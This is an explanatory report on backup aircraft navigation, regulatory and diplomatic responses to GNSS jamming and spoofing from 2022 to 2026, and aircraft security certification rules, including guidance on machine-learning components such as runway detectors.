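Many places share the same elevation, but a sequence of elevations measured along the flight path may match only one location. Matching terrain this way works well over hills and badly over plains or the sea. The radio altimeters on airliners normally measure only up to about 2,500 feet (760 metres), so a cruising airliner would need a different sensor. Interference with the altimeter would also affect the result.

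A star tracker measures the angle between known stars and the vertical. An error of one arcsecond, or 1/3,600 of a degree, shifts the position by about 31 metres. The inertial system usually supplies the vertical, so its errors also affect the position.

Radio jamming does not affect starlight, but a star tracker needs the correct time because the Earth turns beneath the stars. A clock error of one second can shift the calculated position by 460 metres, so the clock must be one that spoofing cannot change. Clouds block the stars, although a cruising airliner is above most clouds.

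Cameras can match the ground below to stored aerial images. The position error depends partly on how well the system knows the camera's angle:

error = height × tan(angle error)

An angular error of 0.1 degrees produces a position error of 5 metres from a height of 3 kilometres and 17 metres from 10 kilometres. Cloud, darkness and open sea can leave the camera with nothing to match. An attacker could also alter the scene to mislead a learned component.

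Boeing's *Beyond GPS* (2025) describes flights that carried a daytime star tracker, a magnetic navigation system and an inertial unit based on quantum sensors. Boeing's software can also combine these with terrain and camera data.

### Magnetic navigation

Magnetic navigation has the most detailed recent test results. Rocks in the Earth's crust slightly alter the magnetic field from place to place, and a computer compares the measured pattern with a map. The sensor measures several fields at once:

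measured field = core field + crustal field + aircraft's field + space weather

The Earth's core produces a magnetic field of 25,000 to 65,000 nanotesla at the surface. The variations from the crust that are useful for navigation are only about 10 to 100 nanotesla over a few kilometres, and the aircraft's own metal and electrical systems can produce much larger disturbances than that.

After correction, the remaining magnetic error limits the accuracy:

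position error ≈ magnetic error / change in field per kilometre

If 2 nanotesla of error remain and the crustal field changes by 20 nanotesla per kilometre, the position is wrong by about 100 metres. Where the field changes by only 2 nanotesla per kilometre, the position error is a kilometre.

The "quantum" sensors in these systems use light to measure how atoms, often rubidium, respond to the magnetic field. They are very sensitive. Q-CTRL, an Australian company, reports noise equivalent to less than a ten-thousandth of a nanotesla in one second of measurement. Removing the aircraft's own magnetic field from the readings is a much bigger obstacle than sensitivity, with either quantum or classical sensors.

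*Airborne Magnetic Anomaly Navigation with Neural-Network-Augmented Online Calibration* (Hager, Nebendahl and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that learns the aircraft's own magnetic field during flight. A physical model corrects for most of that field, and a small neural network corrects for the rest. On recorded flight data, the program matched the accuracy of methods that need training beforehand.

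Q-CTRL published its own measurements from more than 6,700 kilometres of flights in Australia in February 2025. *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (Muradoğlu, Johnsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a best final error of 22 metres, on a flight where the system also received the aircraft's velocity in three dimensions. With only an airspeed sensor, as in a complete loss of GNSS, the error after 365 kilometres was 515 metres. At 15,000 to 19,000 feet (4,600 to 5,800 metres), the error was about 2 kilometres.

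Height reduces accuracy because the magnetic pattern fades. For a repeating pattern of width λ, the fraction left at height h is:

fraction remaining = e^(−2πh/λ)

A 10-kilometre pattern keeps about half its strength at 3,600 feet (1,100 metres), but less than 3% at 19,000 feet. Airliners cruise at about twice that height, where only broader patterns are useful.

Q-CTRL's claim of an error up to 46 times smaller than that of a high-grade inertial system needs careful interpretation. On the 365-kilometre flight, the inertial system was wrong by 19 kilometres and the magnetic system by 515 metres, an error 38 times smaller. The Cessna would have flown the route in little more than an hour, in which a typical airliner's inertial system drifts by about 4 kilometres. The magnetic system's error would be roughly 7 times smaller than that.

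The American company SandboxAQ and Acubed, an Airbus research unit, collected over 150 hours of data on flights across the United States. SandboxAQ (2025) claims a best accuracy of less than 74 metres but says it reprocessed the data after collection. According to Notebookcheck's *Quantum-based MagNav delivers FAA-grade positioning without satellites*, the position error was always within 2 nautical miles and within 0.34 miles (about 550 metres) 64% of the time. Approaches normally require aircraft to stay within almost exactly the same distance, 0.3 nautical miles, 95% of the time. The results therefore support use on routes but not on approaches.

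In June 2026 Honeywell and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit tested a magnetic navigation system on an Embraer 170 jet between Seattle and Alaska. DefenseScoop's *DIU, Honeywell Aerospace flight-test quantum sensing technology for aircraft navigation* quotes an 89% improvement over traditional backups after 4 hours and 23 minutes over the ocean, but does not give the error itself. If the backup drifted by 1 to 2 nautical miles per hour, the magnetic system's position error would have been about 0.5 to 1 nautical mile. That would be useful over water, where the magnetic pattern of the Earth's crust is often weak. D'Urso (2026), in *Northrop Grumman and SandboxAQ Explain How Lumberjack Is Preparing for GPS-Denied Operations*, reported that SandboxAQ's system also flew on a Northrop Grumman drone that summer.

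Public maps still limit this method because they cover the oceans poorly and global ones show detail only down to about 3 kilometres. Strong solar storms can also hide the magnetic pattern. In Q-CTRL's tests, the system tolerated a starting error of up to 4 kilometres, so it might not help an aircraft that spoofing had already displaced by 111 kilometres.

### How the options compare

The accuracy figures below come from different kinds of evidence, so they show only the approximate scale of the errors.

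| Option | Accuracy | Coverage | Weather dependence | Jamming or falsification | Supplies time | Status for airliners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two DME stations | Within 0.3 NM | Land, within line of sight | Low | Both possible | No | Certified and in use |
| VOR | About 1 NM at 57 NM | Land, within line of sight | Low | Both possible | No | Certified and in use |
| Inertial | Drifts 1 to 2 NM per hour | Worldwide | None | Resists both, but false GNSS data can corrupt a hybrid system | No | Certified and in use |
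| eLoran | 0.3 NM judged achievable | Regional, where stations exist | Low | Hard at long range, possible nearby | Yes | No receivers in use |
| LDACS ranging | Not yet established for operations | Land, within line of sight | Low | Jamming possible; forgery depends on authentication | Possible | In development |
| Low-orbit satellites | Depends on the signal | Potentially worldwide | Low | Harder to jam than GPS; forgery depends on authentication | Yes | In development |
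| Terrain matching | Best over hills | Poor over plains and sea | Low with radar | Altimeter interference possible | No | Mainly military |
| Magnetic | About 0.5 to 2 km in tests without GNSS | Needs maps and a varied field | Solar storms only | Very hard at a distance | No | Flight tests |
| Star tracking | About 31 m per arcsecond of error | Worldwide | Needs clear sky | Resists radio attacks but needs a secure clock | No | Mainly military |
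| Camera and map | About 17 m per 0.1° of error at 10 km | Needs visible landmarks | High | Resists radio attacks; altered scenes may mislead it | No | In development |

### One national backup or several independent ones?

Campaigners such as the RNT Foundation want governments to provide a ground-based backup for everyone. An eLoran network could give position and time to aircraft, ships, telephone networks and power grids, whose operators could share the cost. A light aircraft would need only one extra receiver. The foundation's *European Aviation Action Plan for GNSS Interference* (2026) cites a prediction from 2018 European research that some weaknesses would remain even after receivers used several satellite constellations.

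ICAO's policy instead favours combining different sensors. In the design Berz describes, the FMS would compare satellite, inertial and DME data to find which source is wrong, then send a reliable position and time to every system that needs them. A national network, by contrast, is a single target, and an aircraft loses its benefit when it enters a country without one.

Manufacturers that combine these sensors must certify each new one and the software that integrates them, and small aircraft may not have the room or budget for the equipment. Most of the sensors also do not supply the time, which the data link and star trackers need. The FAA plans to get the time for its own systems through telecommunications services, but this alone would not correct a clock on an aircraft.

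For airliners, DME combined with inertial data is the more realistic backup this decade because most already carry both. The argument for a national system is stronger for light aircraft and for timing. Money is the main difficulty. According to Flying, the FAA was studying a new backup for position and time, but in 2015 it postponed the research to 2026–2030. It now has trouble paying to maintain its existing VORs.

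## 2022 to 2026: how regulators, states and airlines responded

Better receivers and backups will take years to reach most airliners. Few of the measures taken in the meantime are binding. Regulators have mainly advised crews, airlines and controllers on how to cope, and governments have protested to the states they hold responsible.

### Safety bulletins and alerts

EASA issued the first European advice, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage Leading to Navigation / Surveillance Degradation*, on 17 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The three-page bulletin was for national authorities, airlines and air traffic control providers. In November 2023, two months after spoofing began to disrupt airliners, EASA added examples of the symptoms to the bulletin.

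In *SAFO 24002*, a safety alert of 25 January 2024, the FAA asked pilots to report interference to controllers in real time and told operators to find out from manufacturers which systems on their aircraft it could affect. The FAA published a longer guide for US pilots and operators in December 2025 and revised it heavily in March 2026. According to AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*, the guide describes signs of interference including time shifts, disagreements between position sources and false terrain warnings.

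EASA published the fourth revision of its bulletin, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations*, on 3 July 2026. It asks national authorities to keep ground beacons and landing systems working and to act against the sale and use of illegal transmitters. It also asks airlines to train their crews, and manufacturers to study what happens when several systems fail at once.

None of this is mandatory. EASA decided that interference was not an "unsafe condition" that would justify a binding directive, although it may reconsider. By contrast, in 2023 the FAA barred airlines from using aircraft whose radio altimeters could not tolerate 5G signals. But airlines could buy filters or new altimeters, whereas no certified receiver that resists spoofing is available.

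The 2026 bulletin also contains phrases for pilots and controllers. In April 2026 CANSO had complained that there was no standard way to report interference or an emergency climb. A pilot can now ask for a "time check" if the aircraft's clock seems wrong, and a controller can warn all nearby aircraft that another aircraft is climbing because of a terrain alert. EASA first called these phrases standard, but in a correction on 22 July it relabelled them "interim" and said that they do not replace the phrases in existing European guidance.

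### Workshops and joint statements

After holding a workshop in January 2024, EASA and IATA called for airlines and authorities to share incident data, for manufacturers to give crews clearer guidance, and for states to keep a minimum network of ground-based navigation aids. They met again in May 2025, and the plan that followed added tighter controls on jamming devices and closer coordination with the armed forces.

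ICAO's air navigation conference in 2024 recommended that states keep enough conventional navigation aids to maintain safety and sufficient capacity during interference. In March 2025 ICAO, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which oversees the international radio rules, jointly urged governments to protect satellite navigation frequencies, keep conventional aids and report interference. In 2026 an ICAO group for Asia and the Pacific drafted common procedures for reporting and coordination.

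These efforts have not reduced the interference itself. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) uses recorded data from member airlines, which lost GPS 28.1 times per 1,000 flights in 2021, 56.1 times in 2024 and 57.1 times in 2025 (a provisional figure). The rate has levelled off at about twice its pre-war level. This rate does not measure spoofing, for which IATA is still developing an indicator.

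### What crews do before, during and after

The FAA recommends that operators identify risky areas, check the notices to pilots and plan extra fuel before departure. EASA wants airlines to plan, where possible, a way to fly the whole route without satellite navigation, and to find out where controllers can give headings.

Airlines may normally fly with certain equipment broken if a list approved for the aircraft type permits it. EASA advises them not to enter a known interference area if a backup to satellite navigation is broken, except for a single flight to a place where engineers can repair it. The remaining backups must also not depend on satellite navigation. For example, two inertial systems that take in satellite positions would not be a sound substitute for a broken DME receiver.

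The notices are hard to use. CANSO found no agreed criteria for when to issue or cancel one. IATA counted 18 different codes for the same kind of event, so software can't reliably filter the notices. EASA supports tablet apps that show recent interference along the route, but their maps don't update in real time.

Crews in an affected area should check the aircraft's position against ground beacons and its satellite time against another clock. They should also listen to the controllers' frequency, where other crews may report trouble first. IATA adds that crews should check their position with a controller before they start troubleshooting.

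EASA also suggests watching the navigation system's estimate of its uncertainty. This works for jamming but can mislead a crew during spoofing. During the spoofing near Bacău, for example, the system still indicated high accuracy.

After leaving an area of interference, the crew can't assume that the GPS receiver has recovered. IATA's procedures call for a conventional arrival and approach, which avoids relying on GPS near the ground. After landing, the crew should record the symptoms in the maintenance log so that engineers can rule out a fault. The airline can then report the interference to the authority that manages radio frequencies and send the data to the manufacturer.

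### Switching off GPS or terrain warnings

EASA has no general rule on when crews may disconnect GPS or silence terrain warnings, and refers them to the manufacturer's instructions for each aircraft type. The FAA noted in a briefing on interference that crews of some aircraft may be unable to deselect GPS or mute false terrain warnings.

If a crew can disconnect GPS, doing so before entering a spoofed area keeps the false position out of the navigation computer. The aircraft then depends on ground beacons and inertial data, and it can't fly satellite-based procedures. On a long crossing without usable beacons, inertial drift could take it outside its route tolerance. A crew that waits until spoofing is obvious avoids needless drift, but by then the false data may have reached the inertial system.

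Switching off the look-ahead terrain warnings adds little risk when an aircraft is cruising far above the highest ground, and it prevents a false alarm from causing a sudden climb or suppressing a TCAS command. Near the ground the risk is much greater, because the remaining basic warnings may come too late to avoid a steep mountain. The crew must also remember to switch the function back on before descending, when they may already be dealing with other failures. If the receiver still holds false data at that point, the false alarms may return or the system may fail to detect a real mountain.

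### What controllers do

Controllers can help most directly by giving the crew a heading, as long as radar shows where the aircraft really is. CANSO published 2024 figures for a region beside a conflict zone, where 513 of the 2,653 interference reports involved aircraft that needed headings.

Controllers must also watch for aircraft whose crews don't realise they are off course. In April 2024 one aircraft in the region turned right instead of left after take-off, which took it towards high ground and arriving traffic. The controller noticed and gave the crew headings.

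CANSO considers fast, unannounced climbs after false terrain warnings the most serious effect on air traffic control. In one case, a crew on approach in clear weather climbed to 6,500 feet, although the published altitude for an abandoned landing was 2,000 feet. In June 2024, an aircraft cruising at 37,000 feet climbed 400 feet towards oncoming traffic at 38,000 feet, which reduced the vertical gap to 600 feet instead of the required 1,000. The controllers had already spotted the conflict and warned the crew.

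An aircraft whose navigation or data link is unreliable may need wider spacing. At cruising altitudes, controllers normally keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically, but some affected aircraft need 2,000. No other aircraft nearby can then use the level just above or just below, so the affected aircraft takes up three levels instead of one. Over the ocean, controllers also lose the automatic position reports that allow closer spacing and must rely on long-range voice radio.

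Controllers can also assign conventional departures, arrivals and approaches, and CANSO suggests that they authorise only these in badly affected areas. Many controllers and pilots rarely use these procedures and need practice. The extra work may also force a control centre to accept fewer flights, so EASA asks providers to review regularly whether their capacity and spacing are still appropriate.

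These methods depend on reliable radar, but some radars take their time from GNSS. In August 2024, spoofing affected three of five radars at one control centre for this reason. All the targets on one controller's screen jumped back to earlier positions for about five seconds, and two disappeared. Engineers disconnected the radars' satellite antennas and switched to internal clocks, which they synchronised by hand.

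Multilateration has the same weakness, since most systems synchronise their ground stations with GPS. EASA therefore wants providers to check that their surveillance would keep working without satellite time.

### Finnair and Tartu

In April 2024 two Finnair flights from Helsinki turned back because GPS interference prevented them from landing at Tartu, in eastern Estonia, where the approach procedures then required GPS. Finnair suspended the route on 29 April and resumed it in early June, once the airport had an approach that did not need a satellite signal.

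The aircraft could fly safely without GPS, but the airport had no published procedure for landing without it. EASA now asks national authorities to identify airports with only satellite-based procedures and to tell airlines which alternatives they can use. If suitable beacons are nearby, an airport can fix this within weeks, much sooner than airlines can replace their receivers.

### The cases against Russia and North Korea

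On 13 June 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden presented evidence on Russian interference to ICAO's governing Council, which is reproduced in ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025). In the airspace the six countries monitored, the share of flights affected rose from about 7.5% in May 2024 to 27.4% in April 2025. The monthly totals of affected flights for January to April 2025 add up to 122,607, so Barodzka's figure of more than 122,000 for the same months probably covers this region and not the whole world.

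The six countries measured the signals' directions from several places and traced them to transmitters in Kaliningrad, Pskov, St Petersburg and Smolensk. This evidence is much stronger than ADS-B data alone, which shows where aircraft lose their signals but not where the interference comes from. The ITU's Radio Regulations Board had already concluded in March that measurements placed the source within Russia.

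The Council's president wrote to Russia on 7 July and gave it 30 days to report what it had done, but Russia did not reply. On 2 September the Council decided that the interference was an infraction of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international civil aviation. On 3 October the ICAO Assembly endorsed that decision and a similar one on North Korea, condemned both countries and called on them to comply. Russia has denied causing the interference, according to Reuters' *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025).

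### Why the law has not stopped the interference

The Council bases its case on the Convention's general purpose of keeping civil aviation safe. Its paper cites no article that specifically prohibits jamming, and the Convention does not define "infraction". An earlier Assembly resolution only urged states not to jam or spoof signals that civil aircraft use.

The international radio rules are more specific and prohibit harmful interference with other countries' services. But the ITU's constitution leaves states free to run military radio installations and requires them to prevent interference only "so far as possible". The six countries argued that a state may deny satellite navigation for defence within its own territory but not in neighbouring countries or over the high seas. That limit is hard to respect near a border because a signal from the ground can reach distant airliners. The Chicago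 Convention also preserves states' freedom of action in war, and it is unclear how far that would excuse effects on countries at peace.

Even a clear breach has few consequences. ICAO has no real enforcement power (RNTF, *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming*, 2025), so any action is up to individual states. ICAO also can't close a country's airspace, so when Ukraine told it in September 2026 that Russian airspace was unsafe, Ukraine had to ask other governments to ban their airlines from flying there (Großwald, *Ukraine Notifies ICAO That Russian Airspace Is Unsafe*, 2026). The Assembly can suspend a state's vote for defying a ruling in a formal dispute, but the 2025 case did not go through that process.

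Russia has faced political consequences, failing to win back its seat on the Council in 2025. The Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in November 2026 that Russia had not stood again. But jamming in eastern Europe had increased that month, according to RNTF's *GPS jamming hits almost all of NATO’s eastern flank in one day* (2026). A government that uses jamming to keep drones away from its bases and cities has more to lose by stopping than by ignoring a resolution.

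The resolutions also leave out some of the worst-affected places. Neither covers the eastern Mediterranean, including the heavily spoofed airspace around Cyprus.

### Notices and stop requests for military tests

Governments have more control over their own jamming tests. In the United States, the FAA publishes notices of planned military jamming, and a pilot who loses navigation can ask the controller to "stop buzzer", a request to end the jamming that the controller passes to the military. AOPA has pressed the FAA since 2019 to make pilots more aware of the tests, and describes the distribution of notices as inconsistent. It promoted the stop request as a stopgap.

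The request has to pass through several people, and on the night of the New Mexico crash it took nearly four minutes to reach the military. Aero Corner's *New Mexico Lawmakers Demand Answers on a Military GPS Jamming Crash* describes coordination by phone while controllers were also guiding the crew around mountains.

There appears to be no public record of a change to these procedures since May 2026. New Mexico's lawmakers wrote to demand answers, and Aero Corner reported that a congressman had asked the NTSB and the Pentagon for a joint briefing. In July the U.S. Department of the Interior sent a bulletin about the tests to everyone involved in its aviation operations. The bulletin may make crews more alert, but it does not change when the military must stop a test or may resume it.

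In Europe, EUROCONTROL has published guidelines for civil and military authorities on planning interference tests. EASA asks national authorities to encourage such coordination before tests and other uses of jamming equipment, but this too is only a recommendation.

### The September 2026 audit

Congress asked its audit agency, the GAO, to examine how well the FAA protects American airspace and international routes from attacks on radio signals. In its report of 21 September 2026, the GAO found that the FAA had identified the threats, including jamming and spoofing, but had not finished assessing the risks or the possible countermeasures. It also found that the FAA's security documents were out of date.

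According to GAO, real-time monitoring tools exist, but the FAA has no defined capability to detect all these threats as they happen, so it can investigate an incident only after someone reports it. If an aircraft is in an affected area for only minutes, the investigation can help later flights but not the crew that made the report.

GAO used eight recommended practices for collaboration to assess the FAA's work with other federal agencies. The FAA fully met two and partly met six. It also lacked procedures for sharing information with airlines and other outside partners beyond its existing working groups.

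The audit also covered text messages between pilots and controllers. These messages have weak authentication and encryption, so an attacker could send a crew a false cancellation of its clearance. That could delay a flight or, in some cases, make it unsafe. A crew with no reason to doubt the message would not check it by voice radio.

GAO made nine recommendations, and the Department of Transportation accepted all of them on the FAA's behalf. This commits the FAA to act but does not yet give controllers any new way to detect interference.

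### Is procedure enough?

Supporters of the current approach can point out that procedures, unlike new receivers, are available now. Most airliners have other ways to find their position, and controllers can often help. CANSO lists no crash among the 2,653 reports from the region beside a conflict zone.

Many pilots reply that procedures don't fix the design fault. The receiver still accepts false signals, and other systems still rely on it. Crews must therefore compensate for a fault they can't fix, and on some aircraft they can't even disconnect the receiver.

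Procedures also add work for the people who carry them out. CANSO warns that pilots may accept higher risks as interference becomes routine, miss unrelated warnings among the many that spoofing causes, or disagree with each other about what to do. Pilots learn to trust their instruments, but during spoofing they may have to start distrusting them within seconds.

The case for relying on procedures is much stronger for jamming than for spoofing. EASA acknowledges that crews may not recognise spoofing immediately, and they can't follow the procedure for it until they do. Better training can shorten that delay.

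Before new receivers are ready, regulators could set a deadline for simpler changes, such as software that rejects impossible jumps in position or a switch that isolates GPS from every system that uses it. In its bulletin, EASA asks manufacturers to assess the effects of spoofing and explain how to cope with them, but not to change the design.

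## 2008 to 2026: aircraft security rules and learned components

A manufacturer needs a regulator's approval to change an aircraft's design, and since 2008 this approval process has covered protection against electronic attack. The rules were written out of concern about computer networks, so they cover an infected maintenance laptop better than a false satellite signal or an altered runway marking.

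### From the Boeing 787 to a proposed rule

The Boeing 787 connected its flight control, airline business and passenger entertainment networks, according to Aviation Today's *FAA Issues Conditions for 787 Network Security* (2008). The FAA had not anticipated this in its general rules, so it wrote special conditions, which are rules for a single aircraft design with a novel feature. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2008) required Boeing to isolate critical systems from the passenger network or protect them from it. A companion set, effective 28 January 2008, covered unauthorised access to the aircraft's systems and data networks.

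The FAA has since written similar conditions for every new airliner design and for relevant changes to older ones. It issued 68 sets between 2013 and 2022, according to its *Equipment, Systems, and Network Information Security Protection* (2024). The conditions generally require the manufacturer to block unauthorised access, prevent harmful changes to systems needed for safe flight, and give airlines procedures for maintaining the protection.

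In August 2016 a working group of industry and government experts unanimously recommended replacing these conditions with one general rule. EASA, which had taken part, added such rules to its certification specifications in 2020. The rules cover small aeroplanes, helicopters, airliners, engines and propellers.

The FAA did not propose its own version until August 2024. The proposal left out small aeroplanes and helicopters because the FAA considered their existing rules sufficient. It would change little for manufacturers of large aircraft, who already meet the same requirements through special conditions. Each set of conditions costs the FAA about $13,500 to process, so a general rule would save it only about $92,000 a year. The larger benefit would be consistency between projects and with Europe.

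The proposal does not appear to have been finalized. On 1 June 2026, Chemical Facility Security News' *Aircraft Cybersecurity Special Conditions* (2026) reported that the FAA had not yet sent a final rule to the White House budget office for approval. In July, GAO still described what the rule would do "if finalized". The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), updated on 15 September, does not list a final rule, but this is weak evidence because the list also omits the radio altimeter rule released in July.

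The FAA still issues conditions case by case. *Special Conditions* (2026), published on 1 June, applies to a Honeywell modification that connects previously isolated systems on the Boeing 757-200 to outside networks. Honeywell applied in March 2025. The FAA did not ask for comments in advance because similar conditions had drawn no substantive ones. Modernising an old aircraft can therefore create new security risks, which the FAA addresses only when someone applies to make the change.

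### The DO-326A process

In 2014, RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published DO-326A / ED-202A, which sets out how a manufacturer should deal with security during certification. DO-356A / ED-203A describes methods for carrying out that process, and DO-355A / ED-204A covers security after the aircraft enters service. Manufacturers may propose another method, but they usually follow these standards to satisfy regulators.

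The process has six main parts:

1. **Scope.** The manufacturer lists the systems it must protect, their connections, and the people and organisations that can reach them. Connections include maintenance laptops, wireless links and memory sticks as well as permanent networks.
2. **Threat conditions.** It works out what an attack could do to the aircraft and grades each effect on the scale used for accidental failures, from no safety effect to catastrophic.
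3. **Risk assessment.** It traces the routes an attacker could take and judges how likely an attack is to succeed. The more severe the effect, the less likely a successful attack must be.
4. **Protective measures.** If a risk is too high, it changes the design, for example by separating two networks or making a computer reject unsigned software.
5. **Assurance.** It reviews and tests the measures, including by trying to break through them. Protection against a catastrophic effect needs stronger assurance than protection against a minor one.
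6. **Evidence.** It gives the regulator a security plan, the risk assessments, the test results and a final summary. It also writes instructions for the airlines that will operate the aircraft.

Judging the likelihood of an attack is the hardest part. Engineers can use past failures to estimate how often a component will break. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, they should both fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. An attacker who can deceive both units with the same false input removes that protection. Attackers also choose when to act and improve their methods, so a lack of past attacks is weak evidence about future ones.

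After certification, an operator must run an aircraft network security programme if the special conditions require it to control a risk. The programme covers access to networks and software, and how staff detect, report and recover from incidents. The operator also reviews threats every year.

The FAA can order changes to aircraft already in service. Its *Airworthiness Directives; Bombardier Inc. Airplanes* (2026) required owners of two business jet models to install locking features on certain network interfaces. The FAA has no equivalent order for receivers that accept false satellite signals.

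### Jamming, forged data and a printed patch

The process applies to "intentional unauthorized electronic interaction", which the FAA defines using an RTCA glossary. The definition covers events that could affect an aircraft through "human action resulting from unauthorized access, use, disclosure, denial, disruption, modification, or destruction" of information or system interfaces. It includes malware and the effects of external systems, but not "physical attacks such as electromagnetic jamming".

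Jamming is therefore outside the definition, even though it deprives the aircraft of information. Manufacturers must still consider the loss of satellite navigation under ordinary safety rules, but the security process does not require them to treat the jammer as an attacker.

Forged GNSS data probably falls within the definition. A spoofer that broadcasts false satellite orbits, for example, deliberately supplies false information through one of the aircraft's interfaces, and the FAA lists digital data from GPS and its augmentation systems among the possible sources of vulnerability.

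Meaconing is less clear, because it leaves the data unchanged and falsifies only its arrival time. The receiver still accepts a signal manipulated to give a false position, although an applicant could argue that this is a radio attack closer to jamming. Treating meaconing differently from other spoofing would make little sense for safety, since both can mislead the same systems.

A printed patch is the most doubtful case. The attacker deliberately changes the information that reaches a camera, which is an aircraft system interface, but makes no electronic connection and may only put paint on the ground. The FAA's proposal does not mention cameras, and one passage excludes "physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming", which would make it easier to leave a patch out. The definition would clearly apply if the attacker instead altered the image file inside the aircraft, even if the software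 made the same mistake.

These boundaries also affect the statistics. GAO wrote in July 2026 that there had been no reports of successful cyberattacks on avionics, an aircraft's electronic systems. The FAA's safety monitoring system had received three reports related to cybersecurity, and officials found that none involved an intentional unauthorized electronic interaction. This record is reassuring about intrusions into aircraft networks, but it does not measure attacks through radio signals. In August 2024, false satellite signals were corrupting the navigation of about 1,500 flights a day.

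### Part-IS and the organisations behind the aircraft

DO-326A covers the security of the aircraft, but an attacker may find it easier to attack the company that writes the aircraft's software. The EU's Part-IS rules address this by requiring aviation organisations to manage information security risks that could affect safety.

Part-IS began to apply on 16 October 2025 to companies that design and produce aircraft, airport operators and providers that manage aircraft parking areas. On 22 February 2026 it extended to airlines, maintenance companies, air traffic control providers, flight schools and several other kinds of organisation, as well as the authorities that oversee them. Some organisations that deal only with light aircraft are exempt, and others can apply for relief if they show that their work creates no information security risk to aviation safety.

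Each organisation must identify the systems and data that matter to safety, assess how someone could compromise them, and reduce unacceptable risks. The assessment must cover connections with other organisations, since a weakness at a supplier can expose the organisation too. Each organisation must also detect incidents, recover from them and report serious ones.

Part-IS has no special requirements for machine learning, but its general duties cover the data used to train a learned component. A company that trains a runway detector should know where its images came from, who can change them and which version it used for each network. It can compute a digital fingerprint of the image collection and check it before training. The check would reveal later changes to any image, but not images that an attacker had falsified before the company computed the first fingerprint.

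Many developers start with a network that another company has trained. That supplier may have no aviation approval, in which case Part-IS does not apply to it directly. The approved company has to manage the risk through contracts, inspections and its own tests. This is difficult if the supplier will not disclose its training data.

The company must also control retraining. Engineers can usually read the changes in a conventional software update line by line, but retraining may alter millions of parameters whose individual effects nobody can explain. The company therefore has to protect every step between the new images and the file that a mechanic loads onto the aircraft.

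### Who oversees security in the United States?

In the United States, a 2024 law gave the FAA exclusive authority to regulate the cybersecurity of civil aircraft, while the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) regulates the security programmes of airports and airlines. This division can be hard to apply when an airline's ground network sends software to its aircraft.

In its July 2026 audit, GAO found that the FAA had defined its role clearly but the TSA had not. The TSA's cybersecurity plan dated from 2018 and did not name the offices responsible for carrying it out. Three of the 11 companies and organisations that GAO consulted had trouble understanding the TSA's role. Three also described confusion over emergency cybersecurity requirements that the TSA issued in March 2023, because they had expected the FAA to set such rules. The TSA clarified 11 months later that the requirements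 did not cover anything that contributes to an aircraft's airworthiness.

GAO was more critical of how the FAA protects its own networks, finding that the agency had fully met three of seven objectives for doing so. The FAA had also left a cybersecurity research programme out of its spending reports to the White House. The budget request for that programme, which develops ways to detect and prevent attacks on aviation, fell from $6.4 million in 2024 to $4.6 million in 2026. GAO made four recommendations to the FAA and one to the TSA, and their parent departments accepted them all.

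The FAA may eventually broaden its rules. Congress told it to convene an expert committee on civil aircraft cybersecurity, and that committee, the Cybersecurity ARC, was still preparing its final report in 2026. The committee asked the FAA to find a forum where it could align its approach with those of EASA and other regulators, including how they oversee organisations. It warned that different national approaches create duplicate work and may weaken safety.

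### What the machine-learning documents add

Conventional software certification relies on tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it. A learned component has no line of code for "find the left edge of the runway", so regulators need other evidence that it will work.

EASA published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021 and expanded it in a second concept paper in March 2024. Under the guidance, a developer should define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and test how stable the component's outputs are. The developer should also identify security threats specific to machine learning, document the defences against them and check that those defences work. The guidance covers data poisoning and adversarial examples but sets no minimum level of resistance to them.

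In November 2025 EASA made its first formal rule proposal on trustworthy AI. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and it would turn much of the earlier guidance into specifications and accepted ways of meeting them. EASA planned a second proposal to apply both to particular parts of aviation.

SAE and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, have been writing a joint process standard, ARP6983 / ED-324. Like older standards for conventional software, it is meant to set out the steps and records needed to develop learned components, from data collection to the finished product. A developer that follows it should be able to show more easily where each image came from. However, careful records alone do not prove that a network will resist a pattern designed to deceive it.

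The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), a non-binding plan, distinguishes components that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. The distinction matters for security because an attacker could use the scenes a component encounters in flight to corrupt what it learns. Fixing the network before service prevents this, although an attacker can still corrupt its original training. The roadmap also recommends introducing AI gradually, starting with uses where a failure would do less harm.

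The EU AI Act is the most explicit about these threats. Its article on robustness and cybersecurity requires developers of high-risk systems to take appropriate measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Most of the Act does not apply directly to certified aircraft, but the EU must take its requirements for high-risk systems into account when writing aviation rules. EASA's proposal is part of that work.

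| Document | Legal weight | Latest confirmed stage |
|---|---|---|
| DO-326A / ED-202A | Accepted way to meet security requirements | In use |
| FAA general security rule | Binding if adopted | Proposed in August 2024; no final rule listed in September 2026 |
| Part-IS | Binding in the EU | Fully applicable since February 2026 |
| EASA concept paper | Guidance | Second issue, March 2024 |
| EASA AI proposal | Specifications and guidance if adopted | Consultation ended in February 2026 |
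| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Voluntary unless a regulator adopts it | In draft in 2025 |
| FAA AI roadmap | None | First version, 2024 |
| EU AI Act | Binding, but mainly reaches aircraft through aviation rules | In force since August 2024, with duties phased in |

### Taking a runway detector through the process

If a manufacturer wanted to certify a camera system that finds the runway and calculates the aircraft's position from the runway's corners, the security assessment would cover the camera, the computer, the file containing the network's weights, the runway database and the port used for updates. The manufacturer would also have to decide whether to include the computers used for training, which are not on the aircraft. Leaving them to the Part-IS assessment is reasonable only if someone checks that there is no gap between the two assessments.

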